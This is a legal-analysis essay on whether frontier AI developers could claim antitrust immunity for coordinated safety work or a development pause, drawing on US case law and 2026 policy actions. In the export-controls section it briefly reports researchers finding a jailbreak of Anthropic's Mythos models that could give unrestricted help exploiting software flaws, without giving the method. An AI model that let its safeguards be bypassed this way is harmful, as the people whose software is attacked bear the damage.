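Early in 1935 the large companies went further, agreeing informally that each would buy the surplus petrol of one or more chosen independent refiners, its "dancing partners", at the going market price. Independent refiners with little storage had been selling their surplus for whatever it would bring, which pulled down prices across the Midwest. In the first month the large companies bought 757 railway tank cars. The Secretary had approved four earlier buying programmes under the code, but nobody obtained approval for this one. The Justice Department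 brought criminal charges. At trial the defendants said their programme had resulted from the "instigation and inducement of the Government itself", but the jury convicted many of them.

An appeals court ordered a new trial for the twelve companies and five individuals whose convictions remained, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that officials' tacit approval could not replace the procedure Congress had set, because otherwise "virtual volunteers" would decide national policy. The Court also found it irrelevant that the purchases served the aims of the recovery statute. Even formal approval would have lapsed when that statute ended in June 1935, and the companies kept buying into 1936.

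The decision concerned a statute with an express procedure for immunity, so it does not directly settle what happens when a statute has none. *National Gerimedical* partly answers that question for informal advice. Formal approval is harder to assess. *Otter Tail* cited *California v. Federal Power Commission* (1962), in which the Commission's approval of a gas company acquisition did not prevent an antitrust suit. That seems to conflict with the broad protection that Sagers finds for conduct an agency has approved, but the two are compatible if the effect of an approval depends on the statute that authorises it. Either way, a cabinet secretary who publicly welcomed a slowdown in AI would give developers less than the oil companies had. Arnott's committees had a written request and still did not have immunity for what they went on to do.

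### What an antitrust savings clause does

Congress can also expressly rule out implied immunity. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors, and it gave regulators detailed powers to enforce this duty. In late 1999 competitors complained that Verizon was failing to fill orders for their customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated, and Verizon agreed to pay $3 million to the US Treasury. Orders from New York's regulator also made it liable to competitors for $10 million. The day after Verizon settled with the FCC, a law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, filed a class action accusing Verizon of monopolisation under Section 2.

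In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), Justice Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the enforcement scheme in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 was in some respects "a good candidate for implication of antitrust immunity". But under the Act's savings clause, nothing in the Act would "modify, impair, or supersede the applicability of any of the antitrust laws". That clause barred implied immunity, however close the regulation was. The more general clauses in the securities statutes did not bar it in *Credit Suisse*.

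Verizon still won, which shows that regulation can help a defendant defeat an antitrust claim even when it cannot provide immunity. The same clause that preserved existing antitrust claims also kept the Act from creating new ones, so a breach of the sharing duty was not automatically an antitrust violation. Under existing antitrust law, a company seldom has to help its rivals, and the Court had to decide whether to add another exception. It declined, mainly because of the regulation. Both agencies had responded to the complaints with penalties and close monitoring, so an antitrust suit would have added little. A suit could also have done harm, because judges would have had to resolve many technical disputes about unfilled orders, and their mistakes might have discouraged legitimate conduct.

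Weinstein counts *Trinko* and *Credit Suisse* among the decisions that seemed to make regulation more likely to displace antitrust law. Jablon, Patel and Nurani (2023), energy lawyers whose clients include consumers and publicly owned utilities, answer that neither decision requires courts to leave antitrust enforcement entirely to agencies. They want courts and agencies to share enforcement.

An AI statute with a clause like the one in *Trinko* would prevent developers from claiming implied immunity under it, but they could still ask a judge to take the regulation into account. This would help them less than it helped Verizon. The claim against Verizon concerned one company's failure to help its rivals, and the Court noted that agreements between companies raise greater concerns about competition. The reasoning also depended on regulators who were already protecting competition. The Court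 contrasted this with *Silver*, where nothing in the regulatory scheme protected competition and the benefits of antitrust suits therefore outweighed their disadvantages. An AI agency that considered only safety would be closer to the regulation in *Silver*.

### Refusals since 2007

Trial judges began refusing to extend *Credit Suisse* almost at once. Rebarber (2011) cites several of their decisions in the article *Credit Suisse v. Billing* and predicts that the ruling will have little effect outside the practices it covered.

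In *Energy Marketing Services, Inc. v. Columbia Gas Transmission Corporation* (2009), energy marketers and other businesses sued a gas pipeline company in the federal district court for southern West Virginia. Pipelines have a powerful federal regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, but the judge denied immunity because he saw less danger of inconsistent standards than in *Credit Suisse*, which he considered an unusual case. Rebarber explains that the decision rested on two differences between the industries. Securities law encourages banks to act together, while energy regulation does not specifically encourage joint action, and the Commission had less authority than the SEC.

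The second difference may not apply to a future AI agency, which could have wide powers. The first would depend on what the agency wanted developers to do together. If it relied on them to share incident reports, they could argue that antitrust suits would discourage them from doing so. That argument would be much weaker for a pause the agency had never encouraged.

A federal judge in Nevada reached a similar result the same year in litigation over natural gas prices. The defendants relied on the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures trading. They satisfied three of the four *Credit Suisse* factors, but the judge found no danger of inconsistent results and denied immunity. Defendants can therefore lose on the conflict factor alone, even when a regulator has authority and uses it.

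That litigation later reached the Supreme Court on a different question, whether federal regulation of natural gas displaced state antitrust claims. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015) the Court held, seven to two, that it did not, even though the federal regulator had authority over the conduct behind the losses, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *United States* (2015). The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption and has its own tests, so AI developers who won implied immunity from the Sherman Act might still face state antitrust claims.

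A finance case, *Dahl v. Bain Capital Partners* (2008), came out the same way. Investors accused private equity firms of colluding when they bought companies. Working in finance did not give the defendants immunity, because the judge found that securities law did not regulate the challenged conduct and that the SEC had no pervasive authority over private equity deals.

Rebarber concludes that only a pervasively regulated industry can qualify for immunity, and even then only for the conduct where antitrust law and regulation clash. She also expected courts not to extend *Credit Suisse* further within the securities industry, although the Second Circuit had already done so in its 2009 short-selling decision. Her prediction has been more accurate outside securities. Sagers found that lower courts had applied the ruling only to exchange-listed securities. The clearest exception is the Seventh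 Circuit's 2020 decision on futures clearing, where the regulator had formally approved the disputed rule.

### Where the narrow reading runs into trouble

*NASD* is difficult to reconcile with the narrow reading. The SEC's informed acceptance of the funds' restrictions can count as a use of its power, but the Court also protected an alleged conspiracy because regulation was pervasive. Still, the SEC could order changes to the NASD's rules, unlike the planning agency in Kansas City, which could not order Blue Cross to do anything.

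*Credit Suisse* is a bigger problem for the narrow reading. In *National Gerimedical*, the Court had looked for a provision that antitrust law would frustrate or a regulator's order that it would contradict. In *Otter Tail*, an antitrust ruling that agreed with the regulator's order raised no conflict. But in *Credit Suisse* the risk of judicial mistakes was enough for immunity, so Sharfman thought an actual conflict was no longer necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *"Clear Incompatibility" Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity* summarised the decision as accepting the banks' argument about pervasive regulation, which is close to what the narrow reading denies.

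A plaintiff can reply that the Court treated share offerings as exceptional, but must then give up the claim that immunity always requires a direct contradiction between an antitrust ruling and a regulator's decision. The plaintiff can still argue that immunity requires the regulator to have power over the conduct. In *Gordon*, *NASD* and *Credit Suisse*, the SEC could permit or forbid what the defendants had allegedly done. Even the active-review standard that Kling favours requires jurisdiction over the conduct. The advisers in Kansas City had no such jurisdiction, so Blue Cross would probably have lost under the broad reading too.

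## What AI companies, enforcers and critics say about an exemption

None of the main arguments in the public debate over AI safety cooperation relies on implied or state-action immunity. Companies, lawyers and officials disagree about whether Congress or the antitrust agencies should give frontier AI developers new antitrust protection, and about how much safety work the developers can already do together without it.

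### Working within existing law

Sam Altman wrote in September that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation", and he also welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Much of the work he described was OpenAI's own. The company now writes a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that a project is safe, before any training run it expects to "significantly increase capability". Altman said that older safety policies had focused on the release of finished models and did not cover development.

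Altman also favoured shared industry standards for safety and monitoring. Current law can accommodate such standards and a company's own safety cases, but his statement does not address the hardest situation, in which developers promise each other to hold back a model.

Miller writes that the existing options for joint safety work offer "different degrees of protection and oversight". A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a planned project, in which the Department states whether it currently intends to challenge the project. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Developers can also write standards through an independent organisation, or avoid treble damages by notifying the government of a joint research venture.

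Some of these routes appear in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rival AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. It chose the experts, quoted them without names and gave no count of the answers, so the survey does not measure what antitrust lawyers in general think.

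Most contributors opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that existing law was sufficient but agency guidance would help. One conceded that companies might avoid useful cooperation for fear of legal risk, yet saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". Another wanted the agencies to answer requests for business review letters promptly, and warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. A third expected a statutory exemption to turn out badly, but wished they had more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. At least one contributor disagreed with the majority and thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

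### Amodei's case for a waiver

The main argument for more protection is that a developer cannot usefully slow down alone. Felstead quotes an essay in which the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, concedes that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. Amodei argued in September that spending an extra year or two making models safer before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Huamani, Amodei wanted the government to mediate conversations between developers "or at least enable" them. Officials could enable the conversations without taking part, but they would have to issue the waiver.

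Amodei also wrote that coordination would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That explains why companies would agree to it, but it also describes the harm that antitrust law tries to prevent. If every leading developer slows down together, none has to worry about losing customers to a faster rival.

Amodei's position had shifted somewhat by November. In September, the second step of his plan was for companies to coordinate with each other. In the sequel, he described that step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and he outlined legislation to do it. He proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and rules on the pace of development. Those rules would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Developers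 would not need an antitrust waiver to follow speed limits set by law.

### Felstead's narrower proposals

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, proposes three ways to protect safety work in particular. He does not want a general exemption, and he accepts that the AI industry is already concentrated and that antitrust enforcers should keep watching it.

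Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages for joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would let developers restrict output to address a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which exchanging information about cyber threats "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". He thinks some exchanges of safety research might already fit that wording, but he would not ask developers to rely on it.

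The third proposal needs no legislation. The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidelines confirming that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In June, Felstead added that the guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a coordinated pause the same way.

Felstead uses OpenAI's charter to show how a safety promise can become an antitrust problem. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful competitor that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Once the two companies worked out the details, a court might see their arrangement as an agreement to limit output. Felstead doubts this will ever happen, because the charter does not define which projects would qualify.

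### The agencies' 2026 inquiry

From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines for companies that wanted to work with competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated, and offered no replacement. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. In the first half of 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI developers.

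The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, submitted one of the more detailed comments. It wants the agencies to restore the old guidelines' safe harbour for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the affected market. For joint research it proposes a limit of 25 per cent, as in the European Union, and a two-year grace period for members whose combined share later exceeds it. ICLE argues that companies with small shares can seldom raise prices or keep out rivals, so the agencies gain little by investigating them.

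These thresholds would do little for the largest AI developers. Suppose three developers hold 30, 20 and 15 per cent of the market. Even the two smallest have 35 per cent between them, which is over both limits. ICLE would also keep the old exclusion for agreements that are illegal per se, so a pact to stop development would probably not qualify at any market share. Large developers would gain more from ICLE's other requests for protection for sharing information about cyber threats and favourable treatment of safety standards that any company can join.

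The inquiry had apparently not produced new guidelines by mid-November, when the Chamber's contributors were still asking for guidance.

### Opponents of an exemption

Despite his vote in 2024, Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that the president would set the government's AI policy.

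The Trump administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers that protect a company from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The concern is reasonable because large developers can afford safety rules that would ruin a small one, and an exemption would also let the large developers compete less hard with each other.

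According to Law360, the companies are asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In his essay, Amodei asked only for a narrow waiver for certain conversations. Either the companies wanted more in private than he did in public, or the two sides are partly arguing about different proposals. The idea also had some support in Congress, where senators sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

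Other opponents of an exemption want the government to regulate AI. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but their article offers a structure for safety talks between developers "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, said in October that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure" and urged Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She was criticising the constitution rather than a waiver, but her objection would apply to a private slowdown too. One of the Chamber's contributors also preferred binding rules set in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not keep the public safe.

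Nick Rowley, the lawyer leading the *Buist* case, is closer to this group than to the administration. Huamani reported that Rowley told the press AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between technology companies controlled safety. Rowley and Amodei both fear a catastrophe but disagree about whether competitors can be trusted to prevent one together.

Ferguson and the administration distrust the companies' requests for both regulation and an exemption. Their remarks do not show that they oppose all AI rules, but they would probably be suspicious of Amodei's November proposals. Critics such as Khan might support some of those proposals.

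### Whether safety can justify a restraint

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main legal obstacle for developers who want to defend a slowdown as a safety measure. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding by barring its roughly 69,000 members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer.

A defendant cannot win by showing that competition itself is harmful, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether price competition made buildings dangerous. It also refused to make a special rule for risky industries. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all injure people if badly made, and the Court said that exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the governing body of college sport asked for lenient treatment because of its social purposes,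 and the Court again replied that such requests should go to Congress.

Lower courts have sometimes been more flexible. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), MIT defended an agreement among universities to offer the same financial aid to any student admitted by more than one of them. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement improved education and gave poorer students more choice. Developers could cite this decision, but those benefits went to the universities' own customers, their students, while a pause would mainly protect people who may never have bought an AI subscription. *Alston* is also more recent and comes from a higher court.

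Safety therefore helps a defendant only where it also serves competition, which limits what Felstead's proposed guidelines could achieve. A court that judged a pause under the rule of reason would not condemn it automatically, but probably would not count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit to competition. The developers would have a better chance arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown harm to competition, for example because the pause was short and covered only one dangerous capability.

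One of the Chamber's contributors saw a danger in asking the agencies to go further. If they approved a slowdown because its safety benefits outweighed its harm to competition, they would be making a judgment outside their expertise. Other industries could then ask them to weigh other social goals in the same way. The contributor still wanted guidance, partly because an agency can correct or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption.

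### Evidence that legal doubt stops cooperation

People who want guidance or a waiver say that companies avoid lawful safety work because they cannot be sure it is lawful. ICLE points out that this harm is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies narrowed, delayed or never began. That also makes the claim difficult to check, and the public evidence for it is thin.

The usual example is a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which covered only models that the companies had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention, but he gives no direct evidence for this. The companies might also have wanted to protect trade secrets. ICLE takes the example from Felstead's article, so it adds no independent support.

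A Bloomberg report from April 2026, which ICLE summarises, is better evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft. They wanted to detect adversarial distillation, in which an outsider copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. According to the report, the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share and would have cooperated more under clearer rules. Legal doubt seems to have limited their cooperation but not prevented it. Besides safety, the companies also have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their products.

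OpenAI's policy chief disclosed in September that the developers were working together to "prioritize safety", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). They had no waiver at the time, which is some evidence that they don't need an exemption to cooperate.

The absence of a coordinated pause is weak evidence of a chilling effect, because developers have other reasons not to pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked developers in an open letter to stop large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead himself says this was because no company could be confident the others would follow.

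Guidance can help when lawyers advise against a project only because the law is unclear. This applies to joint testing, where the law is fairly favourable and companies may be too cautious. But accurate guidance on a formal pact to stop development might only confirm that the pact is probably illegal.

An example of developers scaling back a shared test on legal advice would be much stronger evidence than anything Felstead offers. Anthropic has said that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". If the company has given up a project because of antitrust concerns, it is well placed to describe it.

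### How much protection guidance would give

New guidelines, like a Justice Department letter, would not bind states or private plaintiffs. ICLE, which wants more guidance, accepts that safe harbours are "enforcement-policy statements, not binding legal rules". A judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but could ignore it.

A business review letter is more specific, but the Justice Department can change its mind after sending one. The Department also normally publishes the request with its answer, so future plaintiffs could read the developers' plan.

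Companies can still use such a letter as a guide when designing a project. ICLE cites one from 2020 about Avanci, a platform that licenses many companies' 5G patents together. The Department found the platform "unlikely to harm competition", and one important safeguard was that patent owners could still license their patents separately. Developers seeking a similar letter for a shared testing programme would have a better chance if each remained free to release its models whatever the tests showed, but that condition would rule out a binding pause.

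Agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did with the 2000 guidelines after 24 years. A safety agreement that companies had based on new guidelines could lose that support after a change of administration. A statute is harder to undo, and it can stop private suits. In a useful precedent from cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC announced in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress still enacted an express exemption the following year.

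## Whether any federal or foreign AI body has the required powers

If subscribers sue developers over a safety agreement today, the developers have no new statute or guidance to rely on, but they could argue that federal oversight of frontier AI already displaces antitrust law because several federal bodies now test AI models, collect warnings about them or restrict their export. Under the *Credit Suisse* factors, a court would ask whether a body has authority over the disputed agreement and uses it, whether this creates a conflict with antitrust law, and whether the conduct is at the core of what the regulatory statute covers.

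### CAISI tests models by consent

CAISI works more closely with frontier developers than any other federal body, but no statute created it. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after an executive order by President Biden that President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. In June 2025, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI. It remained part of NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISI therefore depends on the Secretary's power to organise his department and on NIST's general authority to do research and support voluntary standards, so a later Secretary could close it without asking Congress.

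The government has since renamed it again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains. The new name follows a September 2026 order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order kept the existing statutory definition of AI for now, so the new name adds no powers.

NIST's list of CAISI's duties includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The list includes no power to make rules, demand documents, block a release or impose a fine. Lutnick said of the plan in May 2025, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's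 *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

CAISI does substantial testing. By May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and some tests can take place in classified settings.

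Legally, though, each of these is an arrangement between one developer and the government. A developer can decline to sign, and if its model performs badly, NIST hopes only for "voluntary product improvements". As NIST describes them, the agreements don't cover what developers promise each other. CAISI has no power over agreements among developers comparable to the SEC's power in *Gordon* to replace the commissions that stock exchange members had fixed.

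Congress's funding of CAISI is weak evidence of an implied repeal of antitrust law, though developers might argue that it shows Congress has endorsed the centre's work. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, although a bill to put it into statute had cleared only a House committee by late June. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), Congress had kept funding a nearly finished dam that would have wiped out a small protected fish. The Supreme Court still refused to infer that Congress had lifted the fish's protection, because legislators who vote for money can assume that officials will spend it lawfully.

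### What Order 14409 asks of developers

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which mainly concerns AI's use in cyberattacks and cyber defence. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joins can:

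- ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose which partners get early access.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

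Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot rely on the order for a licensing power, but they keep any they have under a statute. This is a little narrower than ruling out licensing, which is how news reports often describe the order. On either reading, the clause damages a developer's claim to immunity, because it would be hard to persuade a judge that the order lets officials supervise a pause by several companies when it does not even let them require a permit for one model.

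The order comes closest to joint conduct in a different section, which told the Treasury to form a cybersecurity clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. In a rule-of-reason case, rivals who work together there could cite the government's invitation to help explain the purpose of their cooperation. But an invitation to fix software does not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development.

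### Why an order alone cannot displace the Sherman Act

Even a stricter order would run into a constitutional problem, because implied immunity depends on a choice by Congress that a president cannot make. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the president cancel individual spending items, because the Constitution gives the president no power to repeal parts of an enacted law.

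Order 14409 does not attempt to grant antitrust immunity. It relies on the president's general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", without naming a statute on AI. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", which includes the Sherman Act. Under its final section, the order creates no right or benefit enforceable against the government "or any other person". A developer would be using the order as a defence, not to enforce a right, but the clause still suggests that the order leaves private parties' rights against each other unchanged.

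An order can have more effect when the president uses a power that Congress has given him, such as the one in section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 708 lets him approve voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for national defence, if he first finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to it. The Attorney General must also consult the FTC chair and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under the agreement. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

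Section 708 is an express exemption, but Order 14409 does not invoke it. The exemption might suit joint work on cyberdefense. It is doubtful that it suits a slowdown, because Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase production of goods. Still, an administration that wanted to protect a joint safety project without new legislation would probably have to start there.

### The White House accord and its task force

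On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that each signatory is to have "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent oversight by its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The pledge mentions future "laws or regulations" but does not create any.

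Competitors who sign the same document have arguably made an agreement, so the accord could attract an antitrust suit. It does not seem to restrain trade, since Basu summarises the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. If the signatories later added a promise to slow down, the president's signature would not protect them from antitrust liability.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes its job as coordinating federal policy and dealing with companies, consumer groups and operators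 of critical infrastructure.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael will build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. Each of the four leaders can use the powers of his own agency, but the task force gives them no additional power over developers.

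Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. It is unclear whether this is the administration's plan or a suggestion by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose priorities the article sets out. The arrangement would resemble securities regulation, which Clayton knows well from chairing the SEC. But the NASD, the securities dealers' self-regulatory body, operated under a federal statute and was overseen by an agency that could rewrite its rules. Without those, a self-regulatory body is legally an association of competitors. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers ran a private system of inspections, hearings and fines to stop shops from selling copies of their designs. The Supreme Court upheld an FTC order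 against them and treated the guild's private policing as a further reason to condemn the scheme.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department has enforceable power over AI models through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the bureau can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the United States. Violators risk fines and prison. The bureau can write general rules or notify one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence.

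According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June 2026, ten days after Order 14409. The letter required a licence before the company could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, and it covered access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Researchers had reported a way around the models' safeguards that could have given users unrestricted help finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models everywhere. On 26 June Commerce let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls.

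Developers could build their best argument for immunity on this episode. They would define the subject broadly as control over who can use dangerous models, much as the Second Circuit did with short selling. Commerce has authority over that subject and has used it. American customers lost access too, so an export control can in practice reach the domestic market. Developers might add that fear of antitrust suits would stop them from comparing the safeguards that Commerce cares about.

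The argument fails because the bureau lacks the required authority. The 2018 Act concerns transfers of technology to foreign countries and foreign people. It does not let the bureau decide how fast an American company trains its next model or what the company promises an American rival. A court could therefore strike down a pact to slow training without contradicting any licensing decision. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review, and the Supreme Court mentioned the lack of specific provision for such review when it refused immunity in *Philadelphia National Bank*.

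A company that only obeys Commerce needs no immunity. If the bureau sent the same letter to four developers and each disabled its model, they would have acted on the government's orders, without an agreement among themselves. If the bureau then lifted the controls and the four agreed to keep their models offline for another three months, the original letters would not protect them, just as approval under the recovery statute would not have protected the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* after that statute ended.

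### The FTC enforces antitrust law itself

The FTC can also bind AI developers. Its statute bans deceptive practices, such as falsely claiming that outside experts have tested a model. It also bans unfair practices, which cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2024 the FTC charged that DoNotPay had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's.

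The FTC's consumer-protection power covers how a company treats its customers. The FTC might use it against a developer that publicly promised to pause training but secretly continued. The power does not let the FTC approve a pause agreed between competitors or set its terms.

The FTC can challenge such an agreement under its other main power, over unfair methods of competition, but that power is a form of antitrust enforcement. The SEC in *Gordon* had aims besides competition, so it might reach a different answer from an antitrust court. The FTC, by contrast, would judge a pact between developers by much the same standard as a court applies under Section 1. Closer FTC oversight of AI companies in this role would therefore be clearer evidence that competition law still governs them.

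Section 11 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, the FTC's founding statute, also provides that nothing in the Act shall "alter, modify, or repeal" the antitrust laws. This language is as specific as the savings clause in *Trinko*. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), the Supreme Court let the FTC pursue cement makers over their pricing system while the Justice Department was suing many of the same companies under the Sherman Act. The Court accepted parallel proceedings over the same conduct because Congress had intended the two kinds of enforcement to overlap.

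Ferguson's place on the task force does not change this. He can speak for the administration's AI policy there, but the FTC acts by a vote of its commissioners. He is also unlikely to support an antitrust exemption for developers. He said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, Godoy reported.

### Foreign regulators and foreign compulsion

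The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside a British government department, resembles CAISI. It tests models with the developers' consent and cannot block a release. It has also carried out joint evaluations with CAISI.

The European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, has powers closer to the SEC's than those of any American AI body. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess dangers and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand information, require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

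A European law cannot support implied immunity, because it is not evidence of what Congress intended. A developer would instead need the defence of foreign compulsion, under which a US court may excuse conduct that a foreign government required, but not conduct that it only permitted. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused American insurers and London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of agreeing to cut back the liability cover that American businesses could buy. The London companies replied that Parliament had set up a comprehensive system to regulate their market and that their conduct was lawful under it.

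The Supreme Court voted five to four to let the claims against the companies proceed. Justice Souter found no true conflict, because British law did not require them to do what American law prohibited, so they could obey both. Justice Scalia, writing for the dissenters, would have held that the Sherman Act did not apply, largely because the conduct took place in Britain and Britain heavily regulated the industry.

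Foreign regulation therefore protects companies less than domestic regulation can. The banks in *Credit Suisse* won immunity even though they, too, could have obeyed both securities and antitrust law by avoiding practices that both prohibited.

A company can still defend itself by showing that a foreign government required its conduct. Chinese makers of vitamin C faced an American judgment of about $147 million for fixing export prices, and argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), the Supreme Court held that judges should consider a foreign government's account of its own law respectfully but do not have to accept it. The Second Circuit then examined the Chinese rules for itself, agreed that they had required the price fixing, and ordered the case dismissed in 2021.

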